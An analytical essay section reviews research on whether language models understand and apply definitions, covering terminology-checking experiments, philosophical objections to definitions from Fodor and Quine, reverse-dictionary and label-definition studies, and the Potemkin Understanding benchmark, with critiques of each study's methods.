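Ejaz, Peña and Herbold tested much stronger models in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026). They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software terms and made one altered version of each. A program deleted a phrase from 2,678 of them. For example, the standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay off "until a failure occurs in a primary element", and the altered version stopped at "occurs". In the other 1,940, the program replaced words with related ones, such as "terms" with "relation".

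Deleting a word from a definition is similar to removing a condition. If someone defined a brask as just "a wooden, locked box", everything in the definition would still be true of brasks, but the conditions would no longer be sufficient. Replacing a word usually makes the definition false of the thing it defines, which should be easier to notice.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected | Rejected after a deletion | Rejected after a replacement | Balanced accuracy |
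|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 48.4% | 83.2% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 91.6% | 98.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 96.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 89.6% | 95.5% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 98.7% | 56% |

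The models rank differently on balanced scores, which are again calculated from the published rates. GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught the most altered definitions but had the lowest balanced score, because it also rejected five out of six correct definitions. Opus 4.6 had the highest balanced score, although it caught the fewest altered definitions. Every model missed deletions more often than replacements. Of the 69 altered definitions that all six set-ups accepted, 62 had lost a phrase.

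Ejaz and colleagues also read 200 of each model's explanations. When Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted an altered definition, its explanation identified the flaw 62% of the time. In the standby redundancy example, GPT-5.2 with reasoning restored the missing phrase by explaining that the spare element takes over when the *primary* element fails, but still judged the shortened definition correct. So the model had the missing condition available but didn't require the definition to include it, a mistake that a person reading quickly might also make.

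They conclude that the models know a lot about the terms but have only a superficial understanding of how they relate. I would put less weight on this than on the difference between deletions and replacements, because the low acceptance rates may have a simpler cause. The prompt reads "Is this technical definition correct?" and has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If the models never saw the term, they had to guess which word was being defined, and rejecting the definition would often be reasonable. The researchers also used only one wording of the question, and "correct" is ambiguous, since a shortened definition can be true of everything it is meant to cover but also of things it should exclude.

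Neither paper shows whether a model that recognises a definition would sort cases by it. The experiments in *Potemkin Understanding* put that question directly.

### Do words have definitions?

This approach depends on the definition being correct. Philosophers have argued for decades that most words have no correct definition.

The best-known critic is Jerry Fodor. Grindrod recounts that Fodor helped develop a theory in the 1960s that meanings are composed of simpler parts, then spent much of his career attacking such theories. *Against definitions* (Fodor, Garrett and colleagues, 1980) argues that philosophers and psychologists don't need definitions to explain how words refer, why inferences are valid, how people understand sentences or how they learn concepts. Pitt (1999), who set out to defend definitions, acknowledged that cognitive scientists had come to treat this paper as the definitive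 refutation.

Part of Fodor's case is that the search for definitions has gone badly. Stainton and Viger (2000), reviewing his 1998 book on concepts, list the claim that most words are undefinable among his familiar complaints. According to Grindrod, Fodor thought the search had produced few successes beyond "bachelor" and "vixen". For example, philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. Margolis and Laurence (2003) give a version of the standard counterexample. Henry watches McEnroe beat Connors on television and concludes that McEnroe is this year's Wimbledon champion. Because of a camera fault, the network is showing last year's final, but McEnroe has just won again. Henry's belief is true and justified, yet few people would say that he knows it.

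This case meets every condition in the definition, but the model should reject it. A tester who used "justified true belief" as her answer key would mark a model wrong for agreeing with most philosophers that the case isn't knowledge.

Even "bachelor" has this problem. In 2003, Margolis and Laurence asked whether the Pope is a bachelor, and whether a gay man in a long-term monogamous relationship is one. Both are unmarried men, but neither seems to be a bachelor, so these cases are as hard to mark as the monk.

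Fodor also pointed to the lack of psychological evidence. If CONVINCE is made up of CAUSE and BELIEVE, people should need more effort to process "convince" than "believe". According to Margolis and Laurence, no experiment had shown such an effect, though they say the experiments may not have been subtle enough. There is also little sign that children learn the parts of a meaning first and then combine them. If people understand "convince" without assembling its meaning from parts, the fact that a model doesn't assemble it either does not show that the model lacks understanding.

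Another of his arguments, the residuum problem, is especially awkward for near misses. If a meaning has several parts, removing one should leave another possible meaning. Removing "unmarried" from "unmarried man", for example, leaves "man". Everything red is coloured, so "coloured" should be part of the meaning of "red", but it is hard to say what the other part would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), the only thing left to add seems to be red itself. Nobody can therefore describe a near miss for "red" that meets every condition except being coloured. A tester can still check that a model infers "coloured" from "red", but she can't test that condition with such a case.

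### Quine's objection

W. V. Quine raised a more basic doubt, about whether there is a fact about what belongs to a word's meaning. Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, as "No bachelor is married" seems to be. Other truths, such as "Some bachelors are rich", also depend on how the world is.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, examined the idea that "No bachelor is married" is analytic because replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" gives "No unmarried man is married", which is true by logic alone. This explanation works only if the two expressions have the same meaning. Quine argued that a dictionary definition can't be what makes them synonymous, because dictionary writers report how people already use words. Explaining synonymy by saying that "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic would be circular, because synonymy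 was meant to explain analyticity.

His example is the pair of expressions "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one organ also has the other, the biconditional "x has a heart if and only if x has a kidney" is true, and the two expressions pick out the same creatures but differ in meaning. A model that sorted every real animal correctly could be using either condition. To find out which, a tester needs an imagined animal with one organ and not the other, which is another reason to prefer invented cases to real ones.

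Margolis and Laurence describe another worry, from Quine, that later discoveries can overturn what looked like a definition. "The shortest distance between two points" seemed a safe definition of a straight line until physicists found that space isn't Euclidean. Hilary Putnam suggested that we could discover that cats are robots controlled from Mars. If we could, being an animal isn't part of the meaning of "cat", even if it seems to be.

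If Quine is right, there may be no principled way to tell whether a model that writes about a married bachelor lacks the concept or has it but holds a false belief about bachelors. This seems to me the most serious objection, since the test was supposed to find models that lack the concept. Noam Chomsky replies, in a passage Grindrod quotes, that whether there are truths of meaning is an empirical question that further research will settle. That may be so, but until then testers can't tell which answers show that a model lacks the concept.

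### Typical and untypical cases

Rosch showed that people are slower to accept atypical cases, and Margolis and Laurence report that people also make more mistakes with them. A model that gets an atypical case wrong may therefore be making the kind of mistake people make.

This matters less than it might seem, because how typical something looks doesn't determine whether it belongs to a category. Prototypical grandmothers have grey hair, wrinkles and glasses. Margolis and Laurence give the example of Tina Turner, who is a grandmother but doesn't fit this picture, and Mrs Doubtfire, a character played by Robin Williams, who fits it but isn't one. People can sort both correctly if they stop to think. Some psychologists have suggested that a concept has two parts, a prototype for quick sorting and a core for considered judgements. Margolis and Laurence doubt that this rescues definitions, because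 the old objections apply to a core that is a definition.

A tester can use the idea without accepting the theory. She can include untypical cases that meet the definition and typical-looking cases that don't, then check which ones the model accepts. If it accepts Mrs Doubtfire and rejects Tina Turner, it is sorting by resemblance.

### Words that suit the test

Quine himself exempted definitions that introduce a new expression purely as an abbreviation. The new expression means the same as the longer phrase because its creator made it for that purpose. Quine called this "a really transparent case of synonymy created by definition". "Brask" is an example, since we know who defined it and when, and nobody can object that an empty, locked wooden box isn't a brask.

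Mathematical terms are nearly as good. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. The number 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13, and no later discovery will change that. Many kinship terms also have clear conditions, at least if adoption and step-families are set aside. Because they describe relations between people, they also allow harder inferences. The encyclopedia entry on analyticity gives the examples that an ancestor of an ancestor of Bob is an ancestor of Bob, and that if Bob is married to Sue, then Sue is married to Bob. A model could store a dictionary definition of "ancestor" and still fail to extend it through six generations.

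Legal terms are more mixed. The parties to a contract can give a familiar word a special meaning that overrides its ordinary one within that contract. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked three language models multiple-choice questions that depended on such definitions, with and without supplying them. Without the definition, the models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. Supplying it fixed most errors on questions the researchers had constructed, but only about half of those on real contracts. Legal definitions often depend on other defined terms and on vague words such as "reasonable". This may partly explain the difference, and it would make it hard to tell which condition a model had got wrong.

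These words are unlike most of the language, which limits what the test can show. *Word Meanings*, a report on how to teach vocabulary, calls precise definition an excellent and necessary step for technical jargon, but describes a scholarly consensus against the usual assumptions about ordinary words. A model might apply the definition of "brask" perfectly and handle "game" or "chair" quite differently, as people probably do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that even when people learn artificial categories, often of geometrical figures or cartoon creatures, similarity to particular examples they have seen has a marked effect on how they sort new ones. A fair comparison would therefore give people the same brask questions rather than assume that they score 100%.

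For an ordinary word, the tester can first ask a group of speakers about each case and keep only the cases on which nearly all of them agree. The test for "bachelor" would keep Tom on the morning after his wedding but drop the Pope, because speakers disagree about whether he is a bachelor.

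## Building a concept from a definition the model is given

A model has no stored definition of an invented word such as "brask", so the prompt has to supply one. The model must then work out from the words of the definition what condition something has to meet to be a brask. Many experiments on this step use ordinary words instead, and ask the model to name the thing that a definition describes.

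### From a description to a word

A reverse dictionary takes a description and returns a word. Given "a small very thin pancake", it should return "crepe". People do the same when a friend describes a word she can't quite recall and they supply it.

To recite a definition, a model only has to produce one familiar phrase for a word, but in the reverse task it must find the same word from many different phrases. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs up in the sky at night" both describe the moon but have no words in common. Single words can also mislead, since "satellite" might suggest a spacecraft and "round" a ball. And because of the reversal curse, a model that learned a definition only with the word first may be unable to get from the definition to the word.

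The lookup program could still pass if it had a large dictionary and printed the headword of the entry that shares the most words with the description. It would name the moon from many descriptions without combining the words in any of them. A language model's training text probably includes several dictionaries, so a high score is weak evidence on its own. Researchers can learn more from how the score changes when they alter the descriptions or the rest of the prompt.

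Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave the task to 15 openly available models with roughly 1 to 13 billion weights. Most of their descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. Each prompt contained up to 48 examples, each with a description, an arrow and the matching word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the word or a listed synonym. With 24 examples, scores ranged from 46.5% for a small Pythia model to 78.3% for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The same Llama 2 model scored 57.2% without examples, though some of the gap may come from answers in the wrong format.

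The same model did worse on all of WordNet, a public database of English word meanings, where it named 40.8% of 117,659 words. If it were mostly retrieving memorised entries, one might expect it to do much better on common words than on rare ones, but the correlation between accuracy and word frequency was only 0.12. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because the most common words, such as "make" and "take", have many meanings and were also hard to name, and a single correlation can't capture accuracy that rises with frequency and then falls.

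Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, extended the experiment to 67 open models. They concentrated on LLaMA3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, in the version trained only to predict the next token. They also had GPT-3.5 write three new descriptions of each object and checked by hand that the descriptions differed.

| What LLaMA3-70B had to name | Correct |
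|---|---|
| THINGS objects, after 1 worked example | 79.5% |
| THINGS objects, after 24 worked examples | 89.5% |
| The same objects, from GPT-3.5's descriptions | 83.0% |
| 21,402 WordNet concepts, including verbs and adjectives | 71.6% |
| THINGS objects, with the words of the description in random order | 77.5% |

The result with new descriptions counts against the simplest kind of memorised dictionary, which needs a word-for-word match. The program that looks for shared words is harder to exclude, because GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions after being given the word and its original definition, and may well have used standard dictionary phrases.

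### Scrambled descriptions

"The father of one's mother" and "the mother of one's father" contain the same words, but one is a grandfather and the other a grandmother. A system that ignored word order would have to give both the same name. Composition requires using word order, so Xu and colleagues shuffled the words of their descriptions to see whether the order mattered.

Shuffling the words of a description lowered performance, but not by much. LLaMA3-70B lost 12 percentage points and kept 87% of its original score. In the 2024 experiment by Xu and colleagues, complete shuffling lowered performance by 18%. Both papers conclude that the models are at least sensitive to the structure of a description, but for most of these objects the words alone were enough. "Night", "sky", "round" and "glowing" suggest the moon in any order, and a person could probably guess it too.

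Even the 12-point loss is hard to interpret, because shuffled text is unlike most of what a model has processed and might cause errors unrelated to composition. Pairs like the two grandparents would be a better test, since both versions are normal English and differ only in word order. Descriptions of household objects probably include few such pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't allow a close analysis of how the meanings of phrases combine.

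The task also contains no near misses. A model that answers "crepe" to "a small very thin pancake" may have used only "thin" and "pancake". To find out whether "thin" matters, a tester would have to give the model the definition "a small thick pancake" and see whether the answer changes.

A model's failure to name an object is also ambiguous, because the model may still have computed something useful from the description, just as a person can know what a thing is for without being able to name it. *Before the Word* (2026) examines cases where a small model couldn't produce the name but could pick out the right description. It tests whether the model's internal state is as consistent across paraphrases in these cases as it is for objects the model can name. The results were mixed.

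### Comparison with human judgements

The 2025 paper's comparison with people relies more on the model's activations than on its answers. Xu and colleagues recorded the activations at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer, just before the model named the object. They treated these activations as the model's representation of the concept and tested whether concepts that people find similar had similar representations.

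The model's similarity scores for 999 pairs of words correlated with human ratings at about 0.77. The best of the older methods, which give each word one fixed list, reached 0.58. The researchers also tried to recover human ratings on particular scales, such as the size of animals. For size, they subtracted the list for "ant" from the list for "whale" and measured how far each animal lay along the resulting direction. Over 52 such scales, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

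The model did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people would call the odd one out. The paper gives its success rate as 63.2% in one place and 52.4% in another. Guessing would give 33%, and the highest achievable rate is about 67.7% because people disagree with each other. Most failures came where people relied on colour or texture, and the model was trained only on text, without images.

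Activations just before a word may mostly reflect which word is coming next. To check this in the 2024 experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced each description with the word itself in some prompts, so that the model was about to produce "crepe" after reading only "crepe". They then assigned each object to the category, such as animals or tools, whose average activations were closest to its own. With activations from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, this method put 89.0% of objects in the right category after a description and 44.0% after the word alone. For the 13-billion-weight version, the figures were 90.4% and 87.1%. Reading a description seems to leave the activations better organised, but much more so in the smaller model.

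These results fit the prototype view of concepts better than the classical one. They show that the similarities between concepts in the model resemble those people perceive, and a whale is similar to a fish in most ways that people notice. They don't show whether a system can still apply "mammal" to the whale. Xu and colleagues also point out that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text, which might explain some of the models' mistakes with concepts.

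### One wrong label among right ones

The 2025 paper includes a more direct test of whether a model acts as a lookup table. Xu and colleagues paired a description with a wrong label in the prompt, then repeated the description for the model to label. For the moon, the prompt might contain "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ K" and end with "Earth's natural satellite ⇒". The wrong label was a random capital letter, a random string about as long as an English word, or the name of a different object. For comparison, a fourth version used the correct word.

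The researchers then added correct examples of other concepts, so that a prompt with N examples had one wrong label and N − 1 right ones. When the wrong example was the only one, LLaMA3-70B copied its label. With all three kinds of wrong label, the model gradually stopped copying and gave the proper word as the number of correct examples grew. The only clue that the label was wrong was that the other descriptions had their ordinary names next to them.

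This rules out a program that searches the prompt for a matching description and prints whatever follows the arrow, because it would print K no matter how many other examples there were. It also rules out a program that ignores the prompt and uses only a stored dictionary, because that program would never have copied K.

But a program could both copy from the prompt and use a stored dictionary. Suppose copying has a fixed strength of 3, and each correct example adds 0.5 to the dictionary's strength. With only the wrong example, the program prints K. With seven correct examples, the dictionary's strength is 3.5, which is greater than 3, so the program prints "moon". The program has two lookup tables and a rule for choosing between them, and it never combines the words of a description into anything.

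Xu and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that relationships among concepts shape the model's answers. The two-table program shows that this doesn't follow from the shift alone. One could test their interpretation by varying the correct examples in the prompt. If relationships matter, examples about stars and planets should help the model reach "moon" more than the same number about spoons and trousers, whereas the two-table program would treat both sets alike.

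The result was stranger when the prompt already contained the correct label. Accuracy fell slightly as the researchers added more examples, and eventually dropped below the average for prompts that didn't contain the answer. The two-table program can explain part of the fall, because gaps in its dictionary would begin to show once it stopped copying, but it can't explain why the model ended up doing worse than it would have without the answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the examples subtly conflict. A person who had just read the right word would probably still give it after reading correct names for other things.

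LLaMA3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, also moved from copying towards the proper word but never recovered its normal accuracy. It did worst when the label was a letter or a random string. In a harsher condition of the 2024 experiment, every example in the prompt had a wrong word. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights fell from 78.3% to 0.1%, and most of the stronger models fell nearly as far. Pythia with 12 billion weights still named 46.3% of the objects, down from 63.8%. The strong models presumably still had the link from a description to its word, but their output followed the pattern of the wrong examples.

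### Words the model cannot have met

A description paired with a random string as its wrong label looks exactly like a definition of a new word. "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ wuxetil" could be a mistake, or it could define "wuxetil" as a name for the moon. If it is a definition, copying the string is correct, and LLaMA3-8B's trouble with random strings looks less like a weakness. The test can't distinguish the two readings because it counts only the ordinary word as correct.

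Even a model that accepted "wuxetil" as a word for the moon wouldn't have built a new concept, since it could use everything it had already stored about the moon. A brask is different, because English has no common word for a wooden, locked, empty box. A good test therefore needs both an invented word and an unfamiliar combination of conditions.

For the locked pine crate in the brask test, the model can use stored knowledge that pine is wood, but the requirement that all three conditions be met comes only from the prompt. The model might succeed by replacing the word with its definition each time and checking each part, which would be a legitimate way to apply a word that is only an abbreviation.

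An invented word still has associations. "Brask" looks like "cask", a wooden container, so a model might pick wooden boxes even without the definition. To control for this, the tester can define "brask" as a metal, open, full box in half of the prompts and check that the answers change to match. She can also leave the definition out of some prompts to see how often the model is right without it.

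Success would show that the model can combine concepts it already handles into a condition, at least within one conversation. With "bachelor", the model may rely on thousands of remembered uses and never assemble a definition.

### Definitions that contradict what the model has learned

When a prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning, the uses the model remembers and the supplied definition lead to different answers. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) used this conflict to test which of the two GPT-4, LLaMA-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B follow on four classification tasks.

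In one task, e-SNLI, the model labels pairs of sentences. If the first sentence is true, the second must be true ("entailment"), can't be true ("contradiction"), or could be true or false ("neutral"). The researchers put definitions of the three labels in the prompt and then swapped them in every possible way, so that "neutral" might have the definition of "contradiction". The other tasks were sorting posts by the aspect of mental well-being they concerned, detecting hate speech, and checking claims against evidence.

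Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for chance. In each table cell, the first number is the score with matching definitions, and the second is the average over all the swaps.

| Model | Sentence pairs | Well-being | Hate speech | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
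| Phi-3 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

If the answer key keeps the ordinary meanings and the three labels for sentence pairs are equally common, a model that sorted perfectly by the supplied definitions would average −0.2 across the five ways of mismatching labels and definitions. In three of them, one label keeps its own definition, and the model would score 0. In the other two, no label does, and the model would score −0.5.

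GPT-4 averaged 0.74 on the sentence pairs, so it must have kept using "entailment" and "neutral" in their ordinary senses most of the time. On the well-being posts, its score fell by half. That could mean it followed the new definitions for some posts, or only that the contradictory prompt confused it. Labels such as "spiritual and emotional" also have a less settled meaning than "contradiction", so a definition can do more to determine how they are used.

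Mohammadi and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They write in the abstract that models often fall back on what they have learned, especially in general tasks, but in their analysis they write that models generally prioritize the definitions in the prompt. For the sentence pairs, the averages support the abstract, but individual cases can support the analysis. In one example, LLaMA-3 chose whichever label had the definition of "neutral" in all six arrangements.

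In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the definitions instead of swapping them. Some versions were badly wrong, such as one defining "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true. Others were slightly wrong, such as one defining "entailment" as a case where the second sentence is *possibly* true. On the sentence pairs, LLaMA-3 scored 0.08 with the badly wrong definitions, 0.32 with the slightly wrong ones and 0.36 with the correct ones. GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions were badly wrong.

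GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the slightly wrong definitions, the same as with the correct ones. Changing "necessarily" to "possibly" should move many pairs from "neutral" to "entailment", so GPT-4 apparently classified the pairs by the usual condition rather than the altered one it was given.

A person who receives an odd definition of a familiar word might do the same, assuming that it contains a typing error, and these results don't show that GPT-4 was unable to follow the new definition. A fairer test would tell the model that the words have special meanings, as contracts do. Even then the definition may not be enough, as Wu and Xiao found with real contracts. The four models here date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may follow such instructions more closely.

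### When a name is enough

If a word is a pointer to a concept, as Lake and Murphy hold, the word alone should be enough for anyone who has the concept, and a definition should help mainly those who lack it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies what information one language model must give another to convey a concept. It uses 1,270 criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and 14 models with 1.2 billion to 73 billion weights.

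In the main procedure, one model marks a set of texts according to a criterion. A second model sees the marked texts and writes a rule that would produce the same marks. The researchers then apply the criterion and the rule to new texts and measure how well the results agree. They considered asking the second model what the concept was, but found that it could produce words that sounded like the rule without being able to apply it.

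They also compared prompts containing the concept's name, a definition, an explanation of how it works, or all of these with examples. None of these prompts worked for models of up to 3 billion weights, which performed at chance even with mechanical rules, like checking whether a text contains a question mark. Explanations worked best for 47% of the criteria at 7 billion weights, while the full set worked best for 66% at 70 billion.

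A large model that does best with a long prompt doesn't necessarily need that much help. A shorter form might also work, and the model may simply make better use of a long prompt. The standard for success was also low, because a form counted as working if it reached 55% balanced accuracy, just above guessing.

Spangher and colleagues report that a concept's name can be enough for one family of models while another family still needs the definition. A tester who finds that one model needs no definition of "satire" therefore can't assume the same of another model. How often a name appears in a large public collection of training text didn't predict when models acquired the concept, and they acquired some criteria with common names, such as "active voice", late. This frequency evidence is rough because the collection may differ from the text these models were trained on.

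When a model can sort texts given only a concept's name, it must have stored some way to sort them, which is more than a link to a dictionary phrase. That way of sorting may be wrong, however. Spangher and colleagues warn that their measure rewards any rule that two models can consistently pass to each other, including a wrong one.

For 65 of the criteria, agreement levelled off below what the best models reached on mechanical rules. Many of these criteria, such as "comic voice", depend on who is writing and for whom. Adding four marked examples to a definition barely helped, and GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than the original 14, stayed below that level on all 65. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed at least moderately on 76% of those. So people seem to share some concepts that nobody has yet managed to convey to these models in words. All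 of the criteria concern the quality or character of a text, and it remains unknown whether the same limit applies to factual concepts such as "prime number", which may be much easier to convey.

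## Stating a definition and applying it

A direct way to test whether a model applies a definition it can recite is to ask for the definition and then set a task that requires using it. In one test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but produced words that didn't rhyme when researchers had it write in that scheme. When they asked it about those words, it answered that they didn't rhyme.

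The example comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, in which Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues had models define concepts and then use them. They call such a failure a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

### Why a short exam works on people

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize their argument that a few good questions can test a person's understanding. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept. For "haiku", X includes poems and possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, where f(x) is 1 if the text x is valid under that interpretation and 0 otherwise. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have. Every member of H other than f* is a way people might misunderstand the concept.

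A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, that nobody with a mistaken human interpretation can get entirely right. In symbols, if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose people misunderstand "haiku" in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others think any three-line poem counts. A teacher can rule out both mistakes by showing a pupil a 5-8-5 poem and asking whether it is a haiku. A pupil who says no must have the right interpretation, so this single poem is a keystone. But a model could say no while following a rule no person would use, such as accepting every 5-7-5 poem except those that end in a question.

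Let M be the set of interpretations that models might have. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests of models if M = H. They need only that every interpretation in M is also in H. If M contains anything else, a model can pass the keystone and still misinterpret the concept, and each text it then gets wrong is a potemkin.

The framework assumes that a model has one interpretation of each concept. GPT-4o's answers about rhyme don't fit this assumption well. The model offered the words as an ABAB rhyme and then denied that they rhymed, and no single function f gives both answers.

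### Seven models and 32 concepts

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Their keystone was a single request to define the concept. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote 224 definitions, and the researchers judged 94.2% of them correct. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then looked at how it did on three tasks:

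- Classifying: the model decides whether an example is a true instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labelled posts from a Reddit forum for the biases.
- Generating: the model writes an instance that also meets extra constraints, for instance an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Editing: the model changes an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

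The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The published averages are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Someone who guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification figures to make a score of 1 stand for guessing. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classification examples wrong. The table shows the classification figures without the doubling.

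| Model | Classifying, wrong | Generating, wrong | Editing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Doubling the error rate is reasonable because it estimates how often a model might as well be guessing. A model that knew the answers to 45% of the examples and guessed on the other 55% would get 27.5% wrong overall. But the doubling makes classifying look like the models' worst task, although they made the fewest errors on it, and a reader who skips the caption will mistake 0.55 for the error rate.

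Only the classification column should be halved, because the researchers note that they doubled only those figures. Halving the other two columns would wrongly bring the rates for generating and editing down to 20%. GPT-4o's results for generating games also show that the rate wasn't doubled. Each model wrote one game for each of the nine game theory concepts, and GPT-4o's potemkin rate for these is 0.78, which is seven errors out of nine. If that rate had been doubled, it would be a multiple of 2/9, which 7/9 is not.

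### How much the errors prove

The main weakness of the benchmark is that no people took it. Mancoridis and colleagues print examples of mistakes that they believe a person who understood the concept would not make, but they selected those examples to illustrate their claim. Their argument depends on how often people who can define a concept misuse it. Many students who memorise definitions for exams could recite the one for a Nash equilibrium and then fail to write a game that has one. The same is true of rarer terms on the list, such as "anacoluthon" (a sudden break in grammatical structure) and "hyperbaton" (unusual word order for emphasis). To find the human rate, a researcher could give people the same 32 concepts, keep the ones each person defined correctly, and count the errors they made in using them.

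Mancoridis and colleagues consider whether stating a definition is too easy a test of understanding. They acknowledge that a teacher might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. So they required models to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and then tested them on ten further examples. Performance improved only modestly. This answers part of the objection, because memorising a definition would not help a model classify the added examples, but there is still no human result for comparison.

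Some errors may have little to do with the concept. A model that writes a good analogy but leaves out the required word "gravity" hasn't misunderstood analogies. One game theory task asks for a 3 × 3 table of payoffs in which all the numbers differ and exactly the specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would need several attempts to make one. Rhymes and syllables are difficult for a different reason, because a text-only model processes tokens and receives no sound.

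The classification error rate also varied by subject. Averaged over the seven models, and with the doubling undone, it was about 21% for game theory, 27% for literary techniques and 35% for psychological biases. Game theory concepts have exact conditions, which a bias such as catastrophizing lacks. If Fodor is right about definitions, few concepts have them. The answer key for the biases was a majority vote among three psychologists, who judged from a short post whether a stranger was showing the bias. A model that disagrees with two of the three may be wrong, or the case may be one on which competent people differ.

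DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, shows the difference most clearly. It got 9% of the game theory examples wrong but 41% of the biases. The game theory examples have definite answers, and the models had just stated the conditions, so the 21% average error rate for game theory is better evidence of a gap between defining and applying than the overall figure. But R1's lower rate on these examples suggests that the gap narrows when a model works through a case step by step.

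R1 did much worse when it had to write games itself, failing about 63% of the time. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time. These rates are based on at most nine responses per model, so they are weak evidence about any one model. But they suggest that recognising an instance and constructing one require different abilities. People, too, can recognise a sonnet they couldn't have written.

### Models that reject their own examples

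A model could have a slightly wrong interpretation of a concept and apply it consistently, like the pupil who thinks haikus are 5-8-5, or it could have no settled interpretation. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In separate queries, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was an instance of the concept.

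They doubled these scores too, so that 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as chance would produce. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself on about 32% of its examples. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03, or about 1.5%. Claude 3.5 scored 0.61 overall and 1.04 in game theory, slightly worse than chance. The average across models was 0.22.

A stable misreading of each concept is therefore not enough to explain GPT-4o's errors. But o3-mini's score doesn't show that its concepts were right, because a pupil who thought haikus had a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would write poems that way, accept them all as haikus and score a perfect 0.

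The researchers also built a test that needs no human graders. They gave a model a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If it answered correctly, they had it write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. It also wrote a second version of each answer with a subtle error. Then, in a fresh query, the same model graded the answers. A grade counted as a potemkin if the model marked "incorrect" an answer it had tried to get right, or "correct" an answer it had tried to spoil. On average, 31% of the grades were potemkins. The reported potemkin rate, 0.62, is double that share.

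Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is a lower bound on the true rate. When the model rejects its own answer, it has made a mistake either in answering, if the answer was wrong, or in grading, if the answer was right. The test doesn't count cases where the model accepts its own wrong answer.

In one example, Claude was asked how two people are related if one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It answered "third cousins", which is correct because the two people share great-great-grandparents. When it was then asked to grade this answer, Claude rejected it.

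The number of times a model disagrees with itself is a lower bound on the number of questions with a mistake, if we count its mistakes as a grader. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. When it grades its answers, it rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones, so it disagrees with itself 14 times. It made a mistake in answering or grading on 18 questions, so 14 is a lower bound on that total, but not on the 10 questions it answered wrongly.

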